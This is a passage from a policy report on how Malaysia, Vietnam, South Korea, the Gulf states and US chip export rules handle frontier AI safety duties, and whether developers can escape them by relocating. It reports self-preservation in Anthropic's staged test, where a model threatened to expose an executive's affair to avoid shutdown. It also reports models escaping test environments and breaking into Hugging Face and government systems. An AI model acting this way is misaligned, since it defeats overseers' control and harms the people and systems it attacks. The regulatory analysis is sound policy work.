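South Korea can fix its threshold more easily than a statute because the figure is in a decree, which the government can change without the National Assembly. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would match the EU and cover more foreign models, but it might also cover Korean ones, which would make the change harder to win support for domestically. A host without its own developers could avoid choosing a number by applying its duties to any company that already has them in the EU or California. Its law would then depend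 on foreign definitions, and would no longer cover anyone if those foreign laws were repealed or struck down.

### Malaysia's proposal

Malaysia has moved more slowly than Vietnam. It started with national guidelines on AI governance and ethics, published in September 2024, which are voluntary. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, wanted a bill ready by June 2026, but the government did not open its consultation on an AI Governance Bill until July. The bill was still in preparation in early December, so its contents could change.

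Malaysia's consultation paper proposes to sort AI systems into tiers by risk and have a central authority oversee them. The bill would apply to systems that companies market, develop or use in Malaysia, even if the systems run elsewhere, so it would cover a chatbot hosted in Singapore with users in Penang.

Malaysia's most interesting proposal would require companies to report near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Neither California nor the EU requires this, so Malaysia would go further than the laws it is copying on this duty, while leaving out most of their others. The rule suits frontier AI well because nearly all of the 2026 break-ins ended without injury, and a government that required reports only after casualties would learn nothing from those cases.

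The value of incident reporting in Malaysia will depend on who has to report. If only Malaysian deployers do, the authority will hear about faulty chatbots and rejected loan applications. A data centre operator in Johor could report an intruder on its network but would usually know little about what a customer's model was doing. The people who see a model trying to escape its test environment work for the developer, and most of them are in California.

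The bill's scope also has a gap. If a model that a developer was still testing abroad broke into a Malaysian government portal, the developer could say that the bill did not cover it, because the model was not on sale in Malaysia and nobody there had chosen to use it. Adding the words "or has effects in Malaysia" would close the gap. South Korea already has similar wording but no duty to report.

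In October 2026 a Malaysian minister referred publicly to Anthropic's reports of AI systems avoiding shutdown, which the company has published since 2025. In one experiment, a model working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal his affair. The test was staged, so Anthropic could publish it safely. If a near-miss rule covered developers' own tests, the Malaysian government would receive results like this directly instead of through the press.

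A minister has expressed concern, but that is far from imposing a duty on Anthropic. The proposal most relevant to shutdown avoidance would require developers to test models for it, or at least to hand over the results of tests they already run. The paper's main proposals include neither requirement. Australia's government moved from general AI standards to frontier duties after a model broke into a government system, and Malaysia has had no comparable shock.

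Malaysia does have some leverage. In January 2026 its communications regulator blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to create sexualised images of real people. The regulator restored access later that month, once the company had added safeguards. It needed no AI law to do this because it already had the power to block a service. The harmful content in this case was visible to anyone, and blocking would be a clumsy response to a poor risk assessment. Still, a company that wants Malaysian users has a reason to respond to the government's concerns.

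A central authority could make it easier for foreign regulators to share warnings with Malaysia. A regulator with a warning would now have to choose between several agencies. New York's office may share incident reports with other governments at its discretion, but it would need a counterpart it trusted. One named office with a secure channel would help even if the bill placed no new duty on developers.

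### The three countries against the six duties

Malaysia has a proposal, while Vietnam and South Korea have laws in force. Both laws still lack working penalties for frontier developers.

| Duty | Vietnam | South Korea | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No | No; results go to the ministry | Not among the main proposals |
| Assess catastrophic risk | No; risk management for high-risk systems only | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations, but without naming any catastrophic danger | Sorts systems into risk tiers |
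| Test the model | No; conformity assessment for high-risk systems | An effort to have high-impact AI verified | Not among the main proposals |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, with a first report within 72 hours for the most urgent | No; companies must monitor and respond | Yes, including near misses |
| Secure the weights | General security duty only | No specific duty | Not among the main proposals |
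| Independent audit | No; outside certification for some high-risk systems | No | Not among the main proposals |

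## What data centre hosts are being made to regulate

American companies design nearly all the advanced chips that AI data centres need, and US export law can follow a chip after its sale. This gives Washington more leverage over compute hosts than any other government has. As with the FATF's grey list, a host may change its rules because it fears losing access, in this case to chips. The United States has used this leverage mainly to keep computing power away from Chinese companies. Hosts have therefore started to regulate who uses their data centres and where the chips go, but have done very little about the safety of the models run there.

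### The Diffusion Rule and its conditions

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, tried to set conditions for data centres almost everywhere. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS gave strategic reasons as well as safety reasons, including the danger that models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

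The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could buy none. The rest, including Malaysia, Singapore, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, each got a quota equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. An operator from one of these countries could install up to about 320,000 in a single country by the end of 2027 if BIS approved it as a "validated end user". The operator then had to meet 19 conditions, and BIS expected an agreement between the operator's government and the United States.

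The regulation itself, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), spelled out the conditions. The ones closest to the frontier duties were these:

- Keep the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated devices, and limit how fast data can leave through every interface that reaches them.
- Meet the standard for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with no windows in the server rooms, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year.
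- Get permission before training a model above 10²⁶ operations outside the eighteen allied countries.
- Count the chips at each facility twice a year and report the totals to BIS. Operators from the middle tier also had to list their customers.
- Report any theft or loss of chips in transit within 30 days.

Under the limit on data leaving, if an interface could leak a model's weights within six months, the operator had to route all access through a narrow, reviewed channel, such as one that only answers users' questions. One terabyte of weights would leak in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so nearly every useful interface to the weights would have needed the narrow channel.

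These conditions required much stronger weight security than California's law does, and an independent audit, though only of security. They did not require anyone to test a model, assess its catastrophic risks, publish a safety framework or report dangerous behaviour. The rule sought to limit catastrophic risk by keeping frontier training out of most host countries.

The US semiconductor industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule imposed a worldwide quota system on mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them. CSIS warned that middle-tier governments would resent being kept a generation behind the frontier. In May 2025, two days before exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so no operator ever had to comply.

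### From shipping chips to renting them

In place of the rule, BIS issued guidance warning companies about the use of American chips to train models for Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that such guidance can matter as much as a regulation, because some licence requirements apply only to exporters who know about a forbidden use, and an exporter who has been warned can hardly claim ignorance.

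The withdrawal left doubt about whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad needed a licence to buy advanced chips. Quartz (2026) reported concern that Chinese companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to buy some of Nvidia's best chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still covered subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

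Chinese companies could still rent computing power. BIS had taken the view in 2009 and 2014 that providing it over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Asia Times describes a case, reported by The Wall Street Journal in June 2025, in which four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre. They did not appear to have broken any law.

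The United States closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips destined for any data centre worldwide that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule exempts recommendation systems of the kind online shops and social media companies use.

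Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. If the servers in Kuala Lumpur held eight H100s each, a common design, the engineers rented about three times the limit. The limit applies to the combined total across data centres that work together as one system, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between two linked sites.

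This threshold is very low compared with those of the frontier duties. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 760 chips would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's. The chip rule therefore applies to far smaller customers than any safety law does, but only if they have Chinese parent companies. A company from anywhere else can train a model of any size in Malaysia without the rule requiring any safety tests.

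Operators' main burden is finding out who their customers are. If a data centre in Johor rents chips to a Singaporean company owned by a Cayman Islands company, which is owned by a firm in Beijing, the operator has to trace the whole chain. It must also keep checking, because it needs a licence if its customers change later. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's start, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

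The rule puts pressure on governments too. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the US export control system. American companies are exempt from this licence requirement as long as exporters report the shipments. American companies' own data centres are the most likely place in Malaysia to find the weights of an American frontier model, so the rule is least strict for the data centres where weight security matters most.

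The November rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export control on model weights. The US standard for protecting weights abroad, the most detailed that any government has attached to trade, depended on that control.

BIS could still attach security conditions to individual licences, and did so in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews applications to sell certain chips to China. Applicants had to describe the physical security of the buyer's site and show that the buyer screened its customers. If the buyer rented out computing power, applicants also had to verify limits on transferring the weights of models trained on the chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. These limits do not cover what the models can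 do.

### How Malaysia has responded

Malaysia has the most at stake. Its data centre capacity was about 100 megawatts in 2023, and CSIS cites a projection of around 3,500 megawatts by 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that. Investors have put nearly $100 billion into the sector since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

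In July 2025, as Washington was preparing chip licensing rules for Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export advanced American AI chips from the country or move them through it. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge research affiliate, argues in Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* that Malaysia preferred tighter controls to a reputation as a weak link. Thailand is more exposed, he writes, because in May 2026 American authorities publicly linked a Bangkok firm to the alleged diversion of billions of dollars' worth of servers to Chinese companies. Singapore already had strong export controls.

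Malaysia's permit covers chips that leave the country, not chips that a Chinese company uses inside Malaysia. This gap became obvious in November 2026, when journalists asked the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about allegations that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, might have helped Chinese users get Nvidia chips. He said the government had no plans to investigate, because he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres. Megaspeed said it took its obligations under US export law extremely seriously.

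On the same day, 12 November, Johari said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning to build a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and how many AI chips they would bring in. Six days later, after the United States had published its rule, Malaysia said data centres must comply with the US rule.

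Malaysia's economy ministry expects to take a separate Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill to the cabinet in 2027, covering pressure on energy and water supplies and data centres' benefits to the local economy, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026).

The table compares the American and Malaysian measures with the frontier duties. It leaves out Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill, which would require reports of near misses but isn't specific to data centres.

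| | Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | US rule of November 2026 | Malaysian data centre and chip measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Customer lists from middle-tier operators | Ownership checks for Chinese control | Planned disclosure of operators |
| Chip location | Counts by site, twice a year | Licences, or reports on shipments to US companies | Export and transit permit; planned disclosure of numbers and sites |
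| Energy and water | No | No | Planned |
| Publish a safety framework | No | No | No |
| Assess catastrophic risk | No | No | No |
| Test the model | No | No | No |
| Report serious incidents | Only lost or stolen chips and breached conditions | No | No |
| Secure the weights | Detailed standard | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly, security only | No | No |

The information Malaysia plans to collect could still be useful for safety. On the same assumptions about chip speed as before, a site with 10,000 H100s could do enough training to pass the EU's compute threshold in about a month. The government could therefore use a register of chips to identify buildings capable of frontier training, but it would not know whether anyone was doing it, or who, unless the law also required operators to report very large training runs.

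Malaysian safety duties would have added most for Chinese developers, whose home law does not impose most of the six duties. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. The American rule will probably shrink that business or push it into licensed sites. That would reduce the number of foreign models trained in Malaysia without any safety duties, though as a side effect of a policy about China.

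Enforcing even these rules will be difficult. Mako points out that Chinese groups often own subsidiaries through layers of companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, and that regulators in the region often lack reliable ownership records. Learning to trace owners will not teach officials to evaluate models. If a small ministry has to do both, it will probably start with tracing owners, because its chip supply depends on it.

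### Trade terms that discourage digital regulation

The United States is pushing Southeast Asian governments to control chips more tightly, but it has also asked them to limit their regulation of American digital companies. The trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 covers both. Malaysia agreed to align itself with American export controls, not to discriminate against American digital services, and not to make American companies hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business.

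Malaysia could still pass an AI law under these clauses. A duty on every company to report incidents would be easy to defend, but one that applied only above a compute threshold would be more open to challenge, because it would fall mostly on American developers and Washington could call it discrimination in practice. A demand for a model's weights, or for detailed documents about its training, might conflict with the clause on proprietary knowledge.

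Indonesia signed its own agreement in February 2026, building on its 2025 tariff deal. The next day, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had led Indonesia and Malaysia to negotiate. Neither country's agreement had taken effect by then, so the clauses are better evidence of what Washington wants than of what either country must do. In May 2026, American business groups made a similar argument to Vietnam without a treaty, when they linked its AI rules to the trade talks.

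Neither the pressure over chips nor the pressure over digital rules gives a host government a reason to adopt frontier duties. A ministry that wants American chips has to check who owns its data centres' customers, and one that wants lower tariffs has to avoid rules that American technology companies dislike.

### The Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have negotiated directly with Washington. Both countries needed licences for advanced chips before the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule restores that requirement. Because their governments back the main buyers, the United States can bargain over each large shipment.

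In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip sales to G42 in Abu Dhabi and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. The full terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they match the Diffusion Rule's conditions. American officials have said the terms are meant to protect the technology from diversion, mainly to China.

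An earlier deal went a little further. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed an assurance agreement, developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, that committed them to follow rules on responsible AI as well as on trade and security. This is the nearest thing to a safety condition on compute supply that any host has accepted. But it is a contract between companies, so it gives a regulator in Abu Dhabi no power to enforce it, and outsiders can't check whether the companies comply.

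Saudi Arabia has also considered letting foreign law govern some data centres on its territory. Estonia set a precedent in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government data at a site there with protections like those of an embassy. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed a broader arrangement in April 2025, in a draft Global AI Hub Law. Under the draft, a foreign government could run a data centre for its own use under its own law, or have an operator host one under an agreement between the two countries. A Saudi provider could also serve private customers whose content came under a foreign country's law, and that country's courts could issue orders about the content.

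Data embassies would probably do little to bring frontier duties to Saudi Arabia. A European developer that kept a model in a hub under French law would take on no new frontier duties, since the AI Act already applies to models sold in Europe. An American company that chose US law would bring no federal frontier duties, because none exist. Saudi Arabia would also give up some authority over what happens in the building. Inspection is more promising. The AI Act doesn't let European officials enter a foreign data centre, but a treaty setting up a hub could, if both governments wanted it.

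### Could chip licences or cloud contracts carry safety conditions?

Some researchers want to use compute supply to spread safety duties directly. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether each country enforced agreed safety standards on its AI companies. Member countries would refuse to export chips and other essential inputs to uncertified ones. This resembles the FATF's evaluations, except that the penalty would be a formal trade restriction rather than banks' caution about dealing with the country. In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies check their customers' identities, keep records, detect very large training runs and cut off customers who broke the rules.

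The two ideas could work together. The United States, for example, might license chips for a Malaysian data centre on condition that its owner add a safety clause to its customer contracts. The clause would require any customer planning a training run above a set size to show that it had a published safety framework and to agree to report serious incidents to the Malaysian government. An outside assessor would check the owner's records once a year. If the owner ignored a breach, it would lose access to future chips.

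The regulatory tools for this already exist. The Diffusion Rule had yearly assessments, and the November rule makes operators investigate their customers and watch for changes in how those customers use chips. BIS could also argue that it has the legal authority, since it justified the Diffusion Rule partly by the risk of AI-assisted weapons. But the US government does not want to use the power this way. The Trump administration has told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so requiring something similar of data centres in Malaysia would be odd.

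A scheme that depends on Washington would also be unstable. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the next administration shelved it. The November rule was unusual because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to a press release from BIS (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Host governments will be reluctant to build a safety regime on rules that change this often.

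There are also practical objections. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it generally can't tell whether the resulting model is dangerous. A clause that used the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss many capable models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to figures Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published in December. Customers could also split their work between unconnected providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest cloud companies, are poor judges of the largest developers because they have invested in them or compete with them.

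The United States has less leverage once the chips have arrived. It can refuse the next shipment, but it would struggle to recover chips already running in Johor. Data centre operators have much more reason to comply if they expect to replace their hardware every few years than if they have already bought all they need.

Hosts could also look for other suppliers. CSIS warned that middle-tier countries might build their own group of AI suppliers or turn to open models, including Chinese ones. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written shortly after the Diffusion Rule, explains that the United States can easily impose conditions only while Chinese chipmakers lack the capacity to compete abroad. They still seemed to lack it in early 2026, when the Chinese authorities wanted the country's technology companies to consider domestic chips first, which would leave fewer for export. The United States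 can probably impose conditions for a few more years, but each unpopular one gives hosts another reason to welcome a Chinese alternative.

Weight security is the duty best suited to a chip licence, because it applies to the building that receives the chips, an assessor can inspect that building, and the United States has its own interest in preventing theft. Testing and risk assessment are poorly suited because they happen elsewhere.

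A host country could also set conditions without waiting for Washington, because data centres need its land, electricity and water. Malaysia already plans to ask operators who they are and how many chips they have. The same law could require operators that store frontier model weights to meet a security standard and tell the government if the weights are stolen.

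## Whether developers can escape the duties by moving

A frontier developer could train a model in one country, keep the weights in another and serve customers from a third. For a company that sells in Europe and the United States, most of these choices do not change its safety duties, because those duties depend mainly on the company and where its customers are. Location matters more for developers that can do without those markets, and for models that a company uses internally but does not sell.

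### Which law applies at each stage

The table divides a frontier model's life into five stages and shows what brings each one under a law.

| Stage | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea and Vietnam | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice to the Commission once the developer knows a model for the EU market will pass 10²⁵ operations | Starting a run above 10²⁶ operations makes the company a frontier developer; New York and Illinois also name development in the state | Vietnam: only for activities in the country | None |
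| Storing the weights | Article 55, through EU sales | The company's own framework | Vietnam: a general security duty for systems in the country | None |
| Testing and internal use | Disputed | The framework covers it; California also gets regular summaries of the risks | South Korea: risk management throughout a system's life, if it affects Korean users or the Korean market | None |
| Release | Article 55, through the market | A public report on the new model | South Korea: risk management results go to the ministry | None |
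| Serving customers | Incident reports, through the market | Incident reports | Vietnam: incident reports | Proposed bill, for systems used in Malaysia |

Training location matters least to whether the duties apply. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started a training run above the threshold, with no condition on where the chips are. The EU regulates models on its market, but its process can begin before they are released there. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model meets the threshold. Under the Act, the two weeks can also start when the developer learns that the model will meet it. Companies reserve chips months ahead, so they usually know this before training ends.

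Training abroad might still let a company avoid EU copyright law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists this gap among the ways that companies could follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. Another is to run a model outside the EU and have people there use its output to make decisions for European customers. The company can then say that a human decision, rather than the model's output, reached Europe. A consultancy in Kuala Lumpur might manage this for clients in Germany, but a frontier developer could not, because its customers want to use the model themselves.

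### A worked example

Suppose a San Francisco company with annual revenue of $10 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in Johor. If each H100 chip again achieves 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run takes about 96,000 chips for three months. In February 2027 the company starts selling the model in the United States, the EU, South Korea and Vietnam. It then has these duties:

- **European Commission:** give notice of the model, test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect the weights and the site in Johor, and report serious incidents. If the company has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, it must also send a safety framework and a report on the model. It needs an authorised representative in the EU.
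- **California:** publish a safety framework and a report on the new model, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use (normally every three months), and report critical incidents within 15 days.
- **New York:** publish a framework, register with the state, and report incidents within 72 hours.
- **Illinois:** file a disclosure statement and report incidents within 72 hours. The published framework and yearly audit follow in 2028.
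- **South Korea:** send the science ministry the results of its risk management, if the system also meets the ministry's other criteria. A company with enough Korean users does this through a local agent.
- **Vietnam:** report serious incidents, within 72 hours for the most urgent.
- **Malaysia:** none of the six duties.

Much of this work is the same, written up for different readers. Tech Policy Press' *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* describes the European duties as a pipeline in which test results feed the documents that go to regulators and to companies building on the model. A developer could reuse most of that evidence in California and South Korea.

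Malaysia hosts the training run but gets no test results or incident reports. If an intruder copied the weights from the site in Johor, the Code would require a report to the Commission within five days, but no Malaysian AI law would require one to the Malaysian government.

| What the company moves | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training, from Johor to Abu Dhabi | Chip licences, local permits, electricity price | All the duties listed above |
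| Stored weights, out of Malaysia | Local security and building rules | Article 55's protection of the model and its site |
| Servers for European customers, from Ireland to Johor | Response times, local costs | All the duties listed above |
| Internal use, away from staff in the EU | Weaker grounds for applying EU law before the model goes on sale | California's rules on internal use |
| Release, leaving out the EU | No duties under Article 55 | Duties in the American states, South Korea and Vietnam |
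| Headquarters, from San Francisco to Singapore | California has fewer executives and assets within reach | Every duty that depends on sales |

A developer can escape a major set of duties only by giving up customers. Moving its headquarters would make California's law harder to enforce, but the developer would still sell in California, and New York and Illinois list deployment in the state as a ground for applying their laws.

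### Three changes to the example

Suppose instead that the company trains the model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The model is below the threshold in the three American states and South Korea but at eight times the EU's. The company must still meet all the duties in Article 55, unless it persuades the Commission that the model carries no systemic risk. It must also report incidents to Vietnam, because that duty has no compute threshold. If the company has already trained a larger model, it must keep its California framework, but the new model falls outside it.

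A company that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations could still come under the state laws later, because California adds the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. Another 3 × 10²⁵ operations would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the 10²⁶ threshold. Doing the extra work in another country would not help, because the law counts operations wherever they happen. A company can therefore avoid more duties by training a smaller model than by moving a larger one to another country.

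Suppose a developer based in Abu Dhabi trains the 3 × 10²⁶ model in Johor and sells it in the Gulf, South Korea and Vietnam, but not in the EU or the United States. It must submit risk management results to South Korea and incident reports to Vietnam. If it also stays out of South Korea, it must submit only the incident reports.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a developer in this position keeps the duties of the model's provider when another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, unless the developer has clearly excluded the EU market. If it has, the other company takes on those duties. A sentence in the terms of service can therefore move them to a much smaller company that had no part in training the model.

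Finally, suppose the San Francisco company publishes the weights for anyone to download. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some rules, but Yew and colleagues note that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Making the weights available to Europeans counts as placing the model on the market, so Article 55 still applies. California's framework and incident duties also apply.

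But some of the duties lose their practical value after release. Guarding weights that anyone can download is pointless, and the developer will often not know about an accident on someone else's server. A Malaysian company could run the model without owing any of the six duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model and offers it in the EU normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, far more than most companies would ever use.

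Some developers write geographic limits into their licences. Meta's licence terms for Llama 3.2, from September 2024, withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model, released that December, excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The EU had an AI law by then and South Korea was about to pass one. The licences don't prevent anyone from downloading the files, so their main effect is to protect the developers.

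### What banks and manufacturers did

Firms in other industries move work to escape regulation, though usually less than politicians fear. Some of the best evidence comes from banks, because money is easy to move and supervisors record where it goes.

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. After controlling for other influences on lending, they found that banks sent more money to countries with lighter rules than their own. The link was much stronger when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well.

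In *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013) studied how banks lend in the countries they expand into, matching 155 banks with 9,613 firms in 16 countries, mostly in central and eastern Europe. Banks that faced tighter restrictions on their activities at home applied looser lending standards abroad. Higher minimum capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect. Both effects were stronger where the home supervisor was less effective. Banks also lent less carefully abroad when they faced more competition at home because new banks could open easily there, so regulation was only part of the explanation.

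Neither study could assign regulations at random, so other differences between countries may explain part of the results. But both indicate that companies can respond to regulation without moving their headquarters. An AI developer could similarly keep its offices in California and take less care in countries where nobody checks, for example by testing less in local languages.

Factories are more like data centres than loans are. Economists have argued for decades about "pollution havens", countries that attract dirty industries with weak environmental rules. In a review of the evidence, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) found that strict rules have small but measurable effects on trade, jobs and where factories are located, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, the quality of local workers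 and closeness to customers matter much more.

*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna 2010) found one of the larger effects, among American companies with factories abroad. It compared companies whose American plants came under stricter air pollution rules with similar companies whose plants did not. The stricter rules led companies to raise their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The most heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries, which suggests they were not simply looking for the weakest rules.

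These findings probably overstate how far frontier developers would move to escape safety duties. A steelmaker that moved production out of the United States escaped American limits on factory emissions and could still sell its steel there. But Article 55 applies to a model sold in Europe wherever the company trained it. In this way it resembles the EU's carbon border charge, which since January 2026 has applied to the emissions from making imported steel and cement.

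### What AI companies have done

Developers have most often responded to European rules by delaying a product's release in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but launched it in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later, and blamed EU competition law for the delay. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached most of Europe in February 2025, less than three months after its US release.

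These products all reached Europe before Article 55 took effect in August 2025, so the delays are evidence about privacy and competition law, and perhaps about companies' general caution. The delays were short because the companies wanted European customers. During a delay, users in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur can use the product while the company is still answering European regulators' questions. If developers delayed frontier models in the same way, host countries would get the models before European safety checks were complete.

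Governments can withdraw products much faster than developers withdraw them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds, and the European Commission had to assess the consequences for European users (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Moving servers out of the United States would have given Anthropic little protection, since the company is American.

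Chinese companies are the clearest case of developers moving work to escape a rule. Until the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, they could rent chips in Southeast Asia that they could not import into China. They wanted computing power rather than lighter safety duties, but their engineers' trips to Kuala Lumpur show that a developer with a strong enough reason can train models abroad with little trouble.

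Moving a company is much harder than moving a training run, as the case of Manus shows. This Chinese start-up, whose AI agent runs largely on other companies' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January 2026, after the purchase was complete. On 27 April, China's state planning agency ordered the companies to reverse the deal, citing national security, according to Kam (2026), *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*.

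Kam, a China specialist at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, explains that Beijing considered where the early research was done and by whom, as well as where the company was registered. She thinks the Chinese government treats its AI founders and engineers as strategic assets that a company cannot freely take abroad. Moving to Singapore could help Manus with foreign investors and customers but could not end China's claim on it. California has no comparable power over engineers who leave, but engineers might not want to move.

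Manus was not escaping frontier safety duties, and it would have owed few if any because it builds on other people's models. Kam still sees a risk of regulatory arbitrage in Southeast Asia that differs by country. In Singapore, officials need to know whether a headquarters there is genuinely independent. In Malaysia, the concern is who uses the data centres and how they get their chips. She proposes common ASEAN rules for screening AI investors, covering who owns and controls a company, where its technology came from and whether outsiders can audit its cybersecurity.

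### Models that companies use but do not sell

Developers often use a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before it went on sale. In May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones on average. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) concludes that it is an open question whether European law covers models that developers use internally before release.

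The models a company uses internally can be more dangerous than the versions its customers use. Companies give staff "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request, and may let models write code on company systems or start training runs, as Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Customers, researchers and journalists can't see what these models do, so a regulator depends almost entirely on what the company chooses to disclose.

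American state law deals with internal use more explicitly than European law does. California requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models, and the state regularly receives summaries of those risks, but not the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper also point out that California and New York leave important terms undefined, including "extensively", which both laws use to describe a company's use of a model inside its own organisation.

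In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the largest confirmed role, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). The break-in is therefore a test case for whether the AI Act applies to models that are not on sale.

By 26 August the Commission had sent general information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). On 9 October it convened its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss models that had escaped control. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that the Commission had asked companies in its first requests, among other things, whether they run models in environments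 the models cannot break out of.

Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

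### The research exemption

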